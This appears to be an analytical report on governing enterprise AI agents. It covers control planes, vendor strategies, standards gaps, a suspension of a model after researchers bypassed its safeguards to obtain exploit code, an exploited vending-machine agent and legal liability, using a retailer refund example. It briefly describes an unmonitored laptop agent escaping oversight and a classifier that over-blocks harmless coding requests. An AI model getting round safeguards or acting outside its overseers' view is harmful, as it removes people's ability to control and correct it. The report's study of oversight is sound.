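| 1. Knowledge authority | What the agent may know | The agent can't open other customers' emails |
| 2. Behavior guardrails | Which actions are technically possible | The refund tool can pay only the card used for the order |
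| 3. Governance | The step from reading to changing something | A $180 refund waits for a manager |
| 4. Coordination | How several agents work together | The log shows which agent assigned each refund |

At every layer, the system must also record each decision from start to finish, keep evidence that nobody can alter undetected, and let customers move their agents and policies to another supplier.

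Ashley argues that without layer 0, all control above it is "advisory". That is nearly right, but the service an agent calls can also enforce limits. If a payment company limits what a credential can do, the limit holds wherever the agent runs. The framework is a checklist for buyers and a plan for vendors, but Ashley offers no measurements of whether systems that follow it are safer.

### Above every platform, or within one

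Vendors agree more on the need for control planes than on how to build them. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes a poll of 47 vendors in which 79% considered the control plane a distinct kind of product and 40% said customers were explicitly asking for one. The 40% figure is probably more informative, because the respondents hope to sell these products.

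In *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, Dunlap (2026), of the research firm GlobalData, sorts the main vendors into two camps. IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow sell a layer meant to sit above all of a customer's agents, whichever company made them. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, for instance, supports agents built with LangGraph or connected through the A2A protocol, as well as IBM's own. Microsoft and Oracle instead keep governance within their own platforms. Microsoft has turned Copilot Studio, originally a tool for building agents, into a place to govern them, but it spreads the controls across products such as Power Platform and Azure. Oracle builds its controls into its cloud.

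The camps overlap. Microsoft says its controls also cover agents that partners built. IBM (2026) says its Agentic Control Plane, which became available in June, applies rules while agents run and shows which agents can access which data. IBM presents these controls as part of how agents operate rather than as a separate layer added later. This sounds closer to Microsoft's approach than to Forrester's, although Dunlap puts IBM in the opposite camp from Microsoft.

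A product that claims to cover other vendors' agents may be able to list them without fully governing them. When Ashley (2026), in *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, examined Salesforce's Agent Fabric in April, the product could find and list agents on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GoDaddy. But it fully governed only agents built with Salesforce's own Agentforce, with fixed rules for handing over work and a way to roll it back. Enforcement for the others was unproven. Salesforce had also introduced approval by phone for risky actions, but Ashley could not yet tell whether it would extend to other vendors' agents. Ashley considered such cross-vendor support "aspirational" at every vendor that had announced it.

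### OpenAI's Frontier

OpenAI entered this market on 5 February 2026 with Frontier, a platform for building, deploying and managing agents. OpenAI (2026) described it as open to agents that customers build themselves, buy from OpenAI or bring from other vendors. Each agent gets its own identity, permissions and guardrails. Frontier also connects to a company's databases, customer records and internal applications, so agents can work from the same information. Agents can run on the customer's machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers. Frontier therefore covers all three of Forrester's planes.

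HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers for OpenAI's Frontier. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* reported dozens of adopters, but OpenAI's announcement said that dozens of customers had piloted the approach. Only selected companies could buy Frontier at first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* noted that OpenAI had given neither a price nor a date for general release.

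By the end of June, HP was extending Frontier to customer service, software development and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI still offers the platform, with engineers from its Deployment Company who work inside the customer's organisation. Frontier's product page has no price and no mention of a general release.

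OpenAI has also released simpler ways to run agents on its own systems. In May, it made shared "workspace agents" generally available to ChatGPT's business customers. Administrators can monitor these agents, and their builders can restrict what they do, as the *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) explain. In September, *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presented a service in which OpenAI runs the Codex harness for its customers. In both cases, OpenAI runs the software that carries the agent's tool calls, so it is well placed to block them.

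Governing another vendor's agent is harder. *Management for Agents* points out that OpenAI revealed little at launch about how Frontier works. Frontier could presumably refuse an outside agent that asks it for customer records, but the announcement doesn't explain how Frontier's permissions would restrain the same agent when it uses a tool on its own vendor's servers. In *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator*, Constellation Research called the product on its own "yet another agent builder and control tower tool" and thought it mattered more as a sign that OpenAI needs to sell more than models.

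### One new limit, three agents

A control plane can block a call only if the call passes through it or if another system enforces its decisions. Otherwise it can at best record what happened. Suppose fraudulent claims lead the retailer to require approval for refunds over $50, instead of over $100. An hour after an employee changes the limit in the control plane, three customers each request a refund for a $62 kettle, and a different agent handles each request.

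The retailer built the first agent itself. The agent's refund calls go through a gateway, which received the new limit at nine, so the $62 refund now waits for a manager. The control plane can also collect the full session log and revoke the agent's credential. The retailer still has to decide in advance whether a gateway that loses contact with the control plane should stop all refunds or keep applying the last policy it received. Stopping would delay refunds to honest customers, but if the gateway lost contact at 8:55 and kept processing refunds, it would still be using the $100 limit.

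The second agent is part of the helpdesk application, and it gives refunds as store credit. The credit exists only in the supplier's system, so the call that creates it never leaves the supplier's servers. The new limit has no effect unless the supplier offers a setting for it and allows the control plane to change that setting. If the supplier exports its logs overnight, the retailer can read about the $62 credit the next morning. The retailer does have some power over the agent, because it can cut off access to the order database. That would stop the agent from looking up orders, but it might also block the application's human users, and the agent might issue credit without the lookup.

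The third agent runs on an employee's laptop. She installed it to help with a backlog, and it uses a browser in which she is logged in to the payment company's website. Nobody has registered the agent, and a scan of Bedrock or Foundry won't find it because it doesn't run there. The refund goes through, and the payment company records it under the employee's name, so the control plane has no sign that an agent was involved.

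If the retailer manages the laptop, it can use its device management software to restrict which programs run and force the agent's traffic through a gateway. That software has to work with the control plane. The retailer may not be able to impose either restriction on a contractor's own laptop.

| Power | Agent built in-house | Agent in the helpdesk application | Agent on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
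| Register it | When the retailer deploys it | If the supplier lists its agents | If the employee reports it or device software finds it |
| Block a refund | At the gateway | Only through the supplier's settings | On a managed device, or at the payment company |
| Record it | Full session log | Whatever the supplier exports | The payment company's records, under the employee's name |
| Suspend it | Revoke its credential and end its sessions | Ask the supplier's software to stop it, or cut off its data | Lock the laptop or the employee's account |

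The payment company could close part of the gap by limiting the employee's account to $50 as well. The limit would apply whether she or her agent clicked the button, and it wouldn't need a control plane. It wouldn't affect the store credit, which the payment company never handles.

The retailer can test its control by changing one limit, sending a test refund through each agent, and checking which refunds the new limit stops. This is more useful than counting the agents on a dashboard, which is a poor measure of control.

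### Rules that software can't decide

Even with complete coverage, a control plane couldn't enforce every rule. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that orchestration can enforce only the rules that software can evaluate with the information it has while the agent runs. They call the orchestration layer the "control plane", while Forrester separates the two, but the argument applies to any system that checks actions as they happen.

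They propose four questions about a rule. Can software *observe* the relevant event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to *decide* automatically? Is there *time* to intervene without defeating the task? And if prevention fails, can someone later *attest* from the records whether the rule held? The answers suggest where to apply the rule:

```
check during the run:  observable AND decidable AND timely
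check afterwards:      attestable, but NOT all three of the above
```

Their example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. The company can enforce a rule that orders go only to approved suppliers, because software can check the supplier's name against a list before sending the order. The company can also require approval for purchases above a set amount.

A rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly is harder to check. A single ranking doesn't show whether the agent habitually puts small suppliers last, and people may disagree about whether price should outweigh a supplier's record on late deliveries. Koch and Wellbrock would leave this rule to human judgment, supported by regular audits. A requirement to treat the retailer's customers fairly has the same problem. To find out whether the agent is unfairly giving fewer refunds to customers who write in poor English, someone would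 have to compare many cases and decide whether another reason explains the difference.

The four questions also help explain what went wrong with the $50 limit. Software can always determine whether $62 is more than $50, but the retailer can observe the refund in time only when its own agent makes the call. With the helpdesk agent, the retailer can check the rule only afterwards, and with the agent on the laptop, it may not be able to check at all. Whether a company can enforce a rule therefore depends on who runs the agent as well as how the rule is written.

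In one of Koch and Wellbrock's variations, the purchasing agent relies on an outdated record and sends an order to a supplier that is no longer approved. The company has a list of approved suppliers, but nothing checks the order against the current version when the agent sends it. More checks don't always help, though. In another variation, a rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency.

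They suggest keeping a minimum record of each action that changes something, so that it can be audited later. For a refund, the record would include the agent's identity and scope, the policy version and decision, the order data at that moment, the exact call, any human approval, the payment reference and a link to the rest of the run. A record that doesn't identify the manager who approved the refund would fail this standard, even if the refund was correct.

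The paper draws on 24 sources and a constructed scenario, and includes no experiment. Koch and Wellbrock accept that sorting rules this way takes judgment, and they want researchers to test whether different people would sort the same rules the same way.

### Should the company that runs the agents also judge them?

Forrester argues for separation partly because of the risk of technical failure. A fault in the helpdesk supplier's platform could make its agent issue too much credit and also disable the platform's monitoring. Incentives matter too, since a supplier that reports its agent's mistakes may lose the customer. Fiddler, which sells a control plane, goes further, arguing that companies that build and run agents cannot own the layer that governs them. That conclusion would exclude many of Fiddler's largest competitors, but companies that govern their own agents do have a conflict of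 interest.

The opposing argument is that the company running the agent has the best information and can act soonest. Anthropic's auto mode can review a command before Claude Code runs it because Anthropic also makes the harness. A separate company would have to ask Anthropic for access to that step or rely on the exported log. Salesforce had the same advantage in April, when it could enforce its rules fully only on its own agents. A control plane for many vendors also creates a new danger, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to change policies or credentials for all of the agents at once.

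IBM and Salesforce sell control planes that sit "above" all agents, but they also offer agents of their own, so a customer of either would still have a vendor supervising its competitors' products alongside its own.

The retailer can let the helpdesk supplier enforce the limit, since only the supplier can do so in time, and still judge the results itself. For refunds in money, it can compare the supplier's log with the payment company's statement, which neither the supplier nor the control plane's seller produces. Store credit is harder to check because the supplier keeps both the log and the balances, but the retailer could place test orders and see how much credit the agent gives. Whether the retailer could leave a supplier with poor results depends on its contract and how much it relies on that supplier.

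### The missing standards

The retailer could lower the limit for all three agents with one change only if their platforms could all process the same instruction. Forrester found in early 2026 that the necessary standards were missing in three areas.

Records are the most mature area. OpenTelemetry has conventions for describing model calls, tool calls and agent creation, and the monitoring company Datadog already supports them. But these conventions were still experimental. They also covered an agent's actions more fully than the business policy that applied to it, and they could not connect one task's records across orchestrators.

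Forrester considers *identity* the most serious gap. No mature standard existed for passing a description of an agent's model, tools, permissions and spending limit from the developer's software to the systems that run and supervise the agent. Neither MCP nor A2A was designed for this. Microsoft's registry describes agents, but it is part of Microsoft's own identity system.

The last gap is the lack of a standard for messages between control planes and orchestration platforms. A control plane has to notify the platform when an agent has lost access to a tool or now needs approval for refunds over $50. The platform has to report unusual agent behavior so that the control plane can suspend the agent. Without a standard, companies have to write the connection to each platform by hand.

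By July, Dunlap found, vendors had generally adopted or endorsed MCP and A2A as a common layer, but the control planes above it remained proprietary. The trace identifiers in that month's revision of MCP should make it easier to connect the records of one task. NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February and asked for comments on agent identity and authorization by 2 April, but this consultation is an early step towards a standard.

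The common layer Dunlap describes doesn't fill the gaps in identity and policy. The retailer's control plane could use A2A to send the helpdesk supplier's agent a task, but lowering the limit to $50 would still require a custom connection or an employee with a login to the supplier's settings page.

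## Which companies can change or cut off an agent, and who answers for it?

The retailer needs its helpdesk supplier's cooperation to lower the refund limit on one agent. It depends in similar ways on the companies that supply its models, host its agents and process its payments. Any of them can change what an agent does, sometimes overnight, but a customer or seller who loses money will usually complain to the retailer.

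The table shows what each party can do about a refund by an agent that the retailer configured and another company hosts.

| Party | Permit | Observe | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Partly: it trains the model and sets terms of use, but doesn't approve single refunds | Usually: every model call contains the context, unless the customer has arranged for no retention | Yes: it can refuse model calls, though the harness may switch models | No: it has neither the money nor the order records |
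| Hosting platform | Yes: its software carries the tool calls | Yes: it stores the session log | Yes: it can end sessions and withhold credentials | Only files and saved state on its own servers |
| Operator (the retailer) | Yes: it chooses the tools and limits | Yes, if the host shares the log | Yes: it can revoke the payment credential | Only in its own records, such as store credit |
| Tool or data owner | Yes: it accepts or rejects each request | Only the requests that reach it | Yes, but only at its own service | Sometimes: a payment company may cancel a refund it hasn't sent |
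| User | Partly: they start the task and may approve steps | Usually only the conversation | Only their own task | Rarely, though a customer can send money back |

Governments are missing from the table because they usually act through one of the parties it lists, as the US government did in June 2026 through a model developer.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday the government placed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required it to immediately block foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

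According to the company's first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but even if the result is right, its customers had already lost access.

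The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic restored its own services first, while customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had only a promise that they would get access as soon as possible.

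If the retailer's refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have had no model to choose its next step that Friday evening, though its tools, credentials and $100 limit would still have worked. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the retailer could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 within the hour. That would have been wise only if it had already tested its refund policy on that model.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which by Anthropic's count blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A refund is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but Opus 4.8 could now handle some steps for an agent that fixes bugs in the retailer's payment software, even though nobody at the retailer has changed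 a setting.

Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. That might make the next suspension easier to predict, but a government would be free to ignore the score.

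### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor's customers had much more warning. Cursor makes a coding tool that offers models from several developers, and Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. It proposed 12 November as the last day, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

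The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not cite any breach by Cursor itself.

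OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be less generous to Cursor, which competes with its own coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as turning access to models into a competitive tool. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

In the end, OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX, which by then had renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the product will offer the GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies disclosed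 no financial terms. Clubic notes OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and that the new protections are too vague to show what would prevent another dispute.

Even so, for 76 days Cursor's customers had to plan for losing models they relied on, because of a change in ownership they had no say in. Their risk depended on whether they used the models through Cursor's contract or their own. IDC pointed out that developers could have continued to use OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, the credentials for a direct OpenAI account. The retailer could ask its helpdesk supplier for the same option. If the supplier then lost access in a dispute with a model developer, the retailer's own account would still work.

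### Leaving a hosted agent

A dispute with a model developer becomes more serious if the developer also hosts the agent. In Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness and stores the session log and credentials. Anthropic argues that most organisations gain nothing by maintaining a harness themselves, because it needs retuning for each new model and doesn't set their product apart. That argument is reasonable for a retailer, whose product isn't software.

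| Part of the agent | What the retailer gains from hosting | What a move to another host would probably involve |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic updates it as its models change | Finding another harness and adjusting the instructions to a different model |
| Session log | Staff can replay a run, and the agent can resume it | Exporting the events, which another harness may not be able to resume |
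| Credentials | An encrypted vault keeps tokens away from generated code | Issuing new tokens for the new host and revoking the old ones |
| Memory | A scheduled process called Dreaming looks for patterns in past sessions and revises the stored memories | Copying the memories and testing how another model uses them |
| Sandbox | The host saves its state when a session goes idle | Little, if the retailer already runs the sandbox itself |
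| Tools | Private "tunnels" let the agent call MCP servers inside the retailer's network | Little, since other hosts can also call MCP servers |

The entries in the last column are inferences from how the service works, and a host could make any part easier to move by offering good export tools. The parts that use a shared protocol or run on the retailer's own machines are easy to move. The history of the agent's work is harder to move, and it becomes more valuable the longer the agent runs.

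Hosting also lets one company change several parts of an agent at once. Anthropic can replace the harness, and Dreaming can revise the agent's memory between sessions. These changes may well improve the agent, but they make a test the retailer ran in March a less reliable guide to how the agent handles refunds in June.

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the harness behind Claude Code, is a compromise. Customers host the agents themselves, keep session data in their own storage and can export records in the OpenTelemetry format, but they also have to handle scaling, isolation and credentials. A retailer that prefers the hosted service can still copy its session logs every night. It can also get its payment credential directly from the payment company, so that it could revoke the credential even during an outage at Anthropic.

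### Amazon's fight over shopping agents

The owner of an endpoint can shut out an agent without a contract with the company that made the agent. Amazon has tried to do this in court and with its own software.

The court case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

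Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. The Assistant shopped there anyway. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent. Such a string contains much less information than an agent ID, but it would have been enough for Amazon to block the Assistant. Amazon still blocked it at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

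Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all.

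Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without Apple accessing the shop. The court found that earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In one, it had held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In another, a browser extension had only collected data passively, while the Assistant does more.

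The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. Based on that wording, the court held that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced it is, and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon with it.

The ruling attributes access to the user, who knows least about how it happens, because the user only picks the product and Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. But the ruling is narrow. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the court limited its holding to the evidence before it and expected the law to change with the technology. The decision also concerns only access to computers, so it doesn't determine who pays if the Assistant orders too many of a product.

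The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon blocked a different agent, Meta's Muse, by technical means. Meta had declined a request to take Amazon out of Muse, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon then used a popup to tell people who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted as customers. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon could evidently recognise Muse well enough to block it.

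On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin points out that both the block and the new complaint rely more on contract law than on hacking law. On 1 December the district judge dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on the route data took between the browser and the servers, so a version of the Assistant that routes data differently could lead to a different result.

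For now, Perplexity has the stronger position in the argument over hacking, but Amazon can still block Perplexity's agents. Slack used the same kind of power when it changed its API terms, and the retailer has it too. If customers start sending agents to its website to file refund claims, it can admit the agents, ask them to identify themselves or try to block them.

### Agents for users and agents for platforms

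The lawsuit stems from a disagreement about whom a shopping agent should serve. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar took the user's side in a 2025 position paper, *Resist Platform-Controlled AI Agents and Champion User-Centric Agent Advocates*. They worry about agents controlled by the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce, or by companies trying to replace them. Such an agent could watch its users more closely than a website does, make it harder for them to leave, and strengthen the company that controls it.

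They instead propose "agent advocates" that users control and that act in users' interests. They think developers' good intentions won't be enough, because running a capable agent takes computing power and access to other companies' services. They therefore call for public access to computing, shared protocols that let agents work across services, safety standards and market regulation.

From the customer's side, the retailer's refund agent is a platform agent. The retailer could instruct it to offer store credit first and mention a cash refund only if the customer insists, whereas an agent working for the customer would ask for the cash.

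Amazon defends keeping control by arguing that an application that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also suspects Muse of capturing and storing customers' login details, and says that outside agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment details because they go into secure storage.

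Platform agents have advantages beyond those in Amazon's complaint. A shop's own agent can check stock and order history directly instead of guessing from screenshots. If it makes a mistake, the customer deals with one company, which has the records and can correct the order. These advantages are real when the customer and the shop want the same thing, such as finding a lost parcel, but weaker when their interests conflict, as they do over price.

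Amazon is also an interested party. It launched its own agentic products in 2025, and The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. But neither Muse nor the Assistant is clearly an agent advocate. Muse comes from Meta, one of the largest platforms, and the Assistant can't decide what to click without Perplexity's servers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want users to control their agents, and running errands for a user isn't enough to meet that standard.

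### Who decides on changes to MCP

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose shared protocols as one remedy, so it matters who controls them. Anthropic ran MCP for its first year. In December 2025 it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation.

The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but MCP's maintainers kept authority over technical changes, which contributors propose in writing for public discussion. The transfer therefore made it harder for Anthropic to take the protocol back or close it, but didn't by itself give the technical decisions to new people.

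MCP's maintainers can change the protocol for everyone at once, but they can't disconnect a particular retailer because MCP has no central server. Two programs can also keep using an old version for as long as both support it. When the July 2026 revision removed sessions, every company whose gateway had relied on session IDs needed another way to connect an agent's calls. A retailer can comment on a proposed change, but its payment company and its model developer are much more likely to have engineers who follow the discussion.

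### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A company can have more than one role, and the retailer's role depends on where its agent came from.

| Role in the Act | Who that is in the refund example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for models with systemic risk, also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents |
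| Provider of an AI system | The helpdesk supplier for its own agent; the retailer for an agent it builds and uses under its own name | For high-risk systems, manage risks, enable logging and human oversight, and show before release that the system meets the requirements |
| Deployer | The retailer, for any agent it uses | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

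Most of the duties in the lower two rows apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many aren't high-risk. An agent that refunds kettles probably isn't, but a similar agent that the retailer used to screen job applicants probably would be.

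The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU completed in the summer of 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. A retailer that started using a hiring agent in December 2026 would therefore have about a year before the high-risk duties applied.

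Regulating the top of the chain is attractive because there are few model developers and very many retailers. For this reason, the Act gives developers of the most capable models extra duties. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet these duties and includes extensive measures against misuse. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on three assumptions that are harder to meet with agents: that regulators can tell where a system begins and ends when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the different companies have clear roles.

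Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business, first in its own offices, where it lost money and sold metal cubes below cost. The business did much better with improved models and a second agent as "CEO". But when the same system ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Journalists there found ways to exploit it despite the improvements. Testing in Anthropic's offices could not have measured that risk, because part of it came from the journalists.

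A model developer can reduce how often its models follow hidden instructions, but it doesn't know that a retailer's refund tool accepts any amount under $100 or that the money may come from a small seller. The retailer knows both but can't inspect the model's training. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They call the result a "many hands" problem and conclude that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. More broadly, they recommend moving away from rules built around a single model or system.

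They also doubt that regulators can keep up. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and both can be responsible for the same agent because its model and its use come under different rules. Occasional inspections also work poorly for a system whose tools and memory change from week to week.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, asks the organisation that uses an agent to assess the risks and limit the agent's access and independence beforehand, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The retailer could apply this to refunds without deciding whether they count as high-risk. Its $100 limit, a named manager for larger refunds and tests before each change of model would be a good start.

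The framework is voluntary, so unlike the EU's Act it imposes no fines. Following it doesn't release the retailer from ordinary legal responsibility for what its agent does. Its advantage is that it deals directly with tools, permissions and approval, while the EU wrote its Act before agents were in wide use.

In the United States, NIST's initiative on agent standards is at an earlier stage. NIST has consulted on how organisations can identify an agent, establish what it is allowed to do and record its actions. Good methods for doing this would help the retailer prove which agent issued a refund and for whom. But NIST develops voluntary standards and doesn't decide who owes the seller money.

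The US government still has significant power over agents. Its export order made Fable 5 unavailable to users around the world in one evening, while the EU's high-risk rules had yet to take effect. But that power was crude, because it switched off the model for everyone and couldn't target a single badly configured refund tool.

### Who answers for the refund

Suppose the retailer's in-house agent makes the mistaken $98 refund, and the money comes from a marketplace seller's balance. The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for the seller. Whether the seller gets the money back depends on contracts and ordinary liability law, which differ between countries. The seller has a contract with the retailer and probably none with the model developer, the host or the payment company, so it will almost certainly seek the money from the retailer.

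*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. It starts from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems of independent parts, in which nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else. Whoever receives something can refuse it, so responsibility moves downstream with each acceptance. On this account, the model provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it, but the agent's software doesn't have to act on the response.

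This argument is about cause and effect, and courts needn't follow it. It is still persuasive for the in-house agent, because the retailer could have had its refund server look up the price. It is weaker when the party downstream can't refuse. The helpdesk supplier's agent creates store credit on the supplier's own servers, so the retailer never gets a chance to reject it. Burgess accepts that users of a service often have little ability to refuse a request, and that they take on responsibility through terms they agreed to long ago with "half a thought". That may be the retailer's legal position, but it hardly shows that the retailer controlled the outcome.

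The gap between responsibility and power depends on what went wrong:

| Event | Who would probably have to deal with the loss first | Who had the practical power |
|---|---|---|
| The in-house agent refunds $98 instead of $62 | The retailer | The retailer could have prevented it; getting the money back requires the customer, the bank or the payment company |
| The helpdesk agent gives a $62 credit without the approval required above $50 | The retailer | The supplier |
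| A government order suspends the model, and refunds are a week late | The retailer | The government and the model developer; the retailer, if it had tested a second model |
| A customer's shopping agent orders the wrong kettle | The customer | The agent's maker, whose servers chose the clicks; the retailer, which can accept the return |

Contracts can narrow the gap in the second and third rows. The retailer could ask the helpdesk supplier to cover credits above an agreed limit, provide logs within a day and give notice before it changes the model. A large chain might get these terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the supplier's standard ones. The marketplace seller isn't a party to the contract and may never learn that the supplier's log exists.
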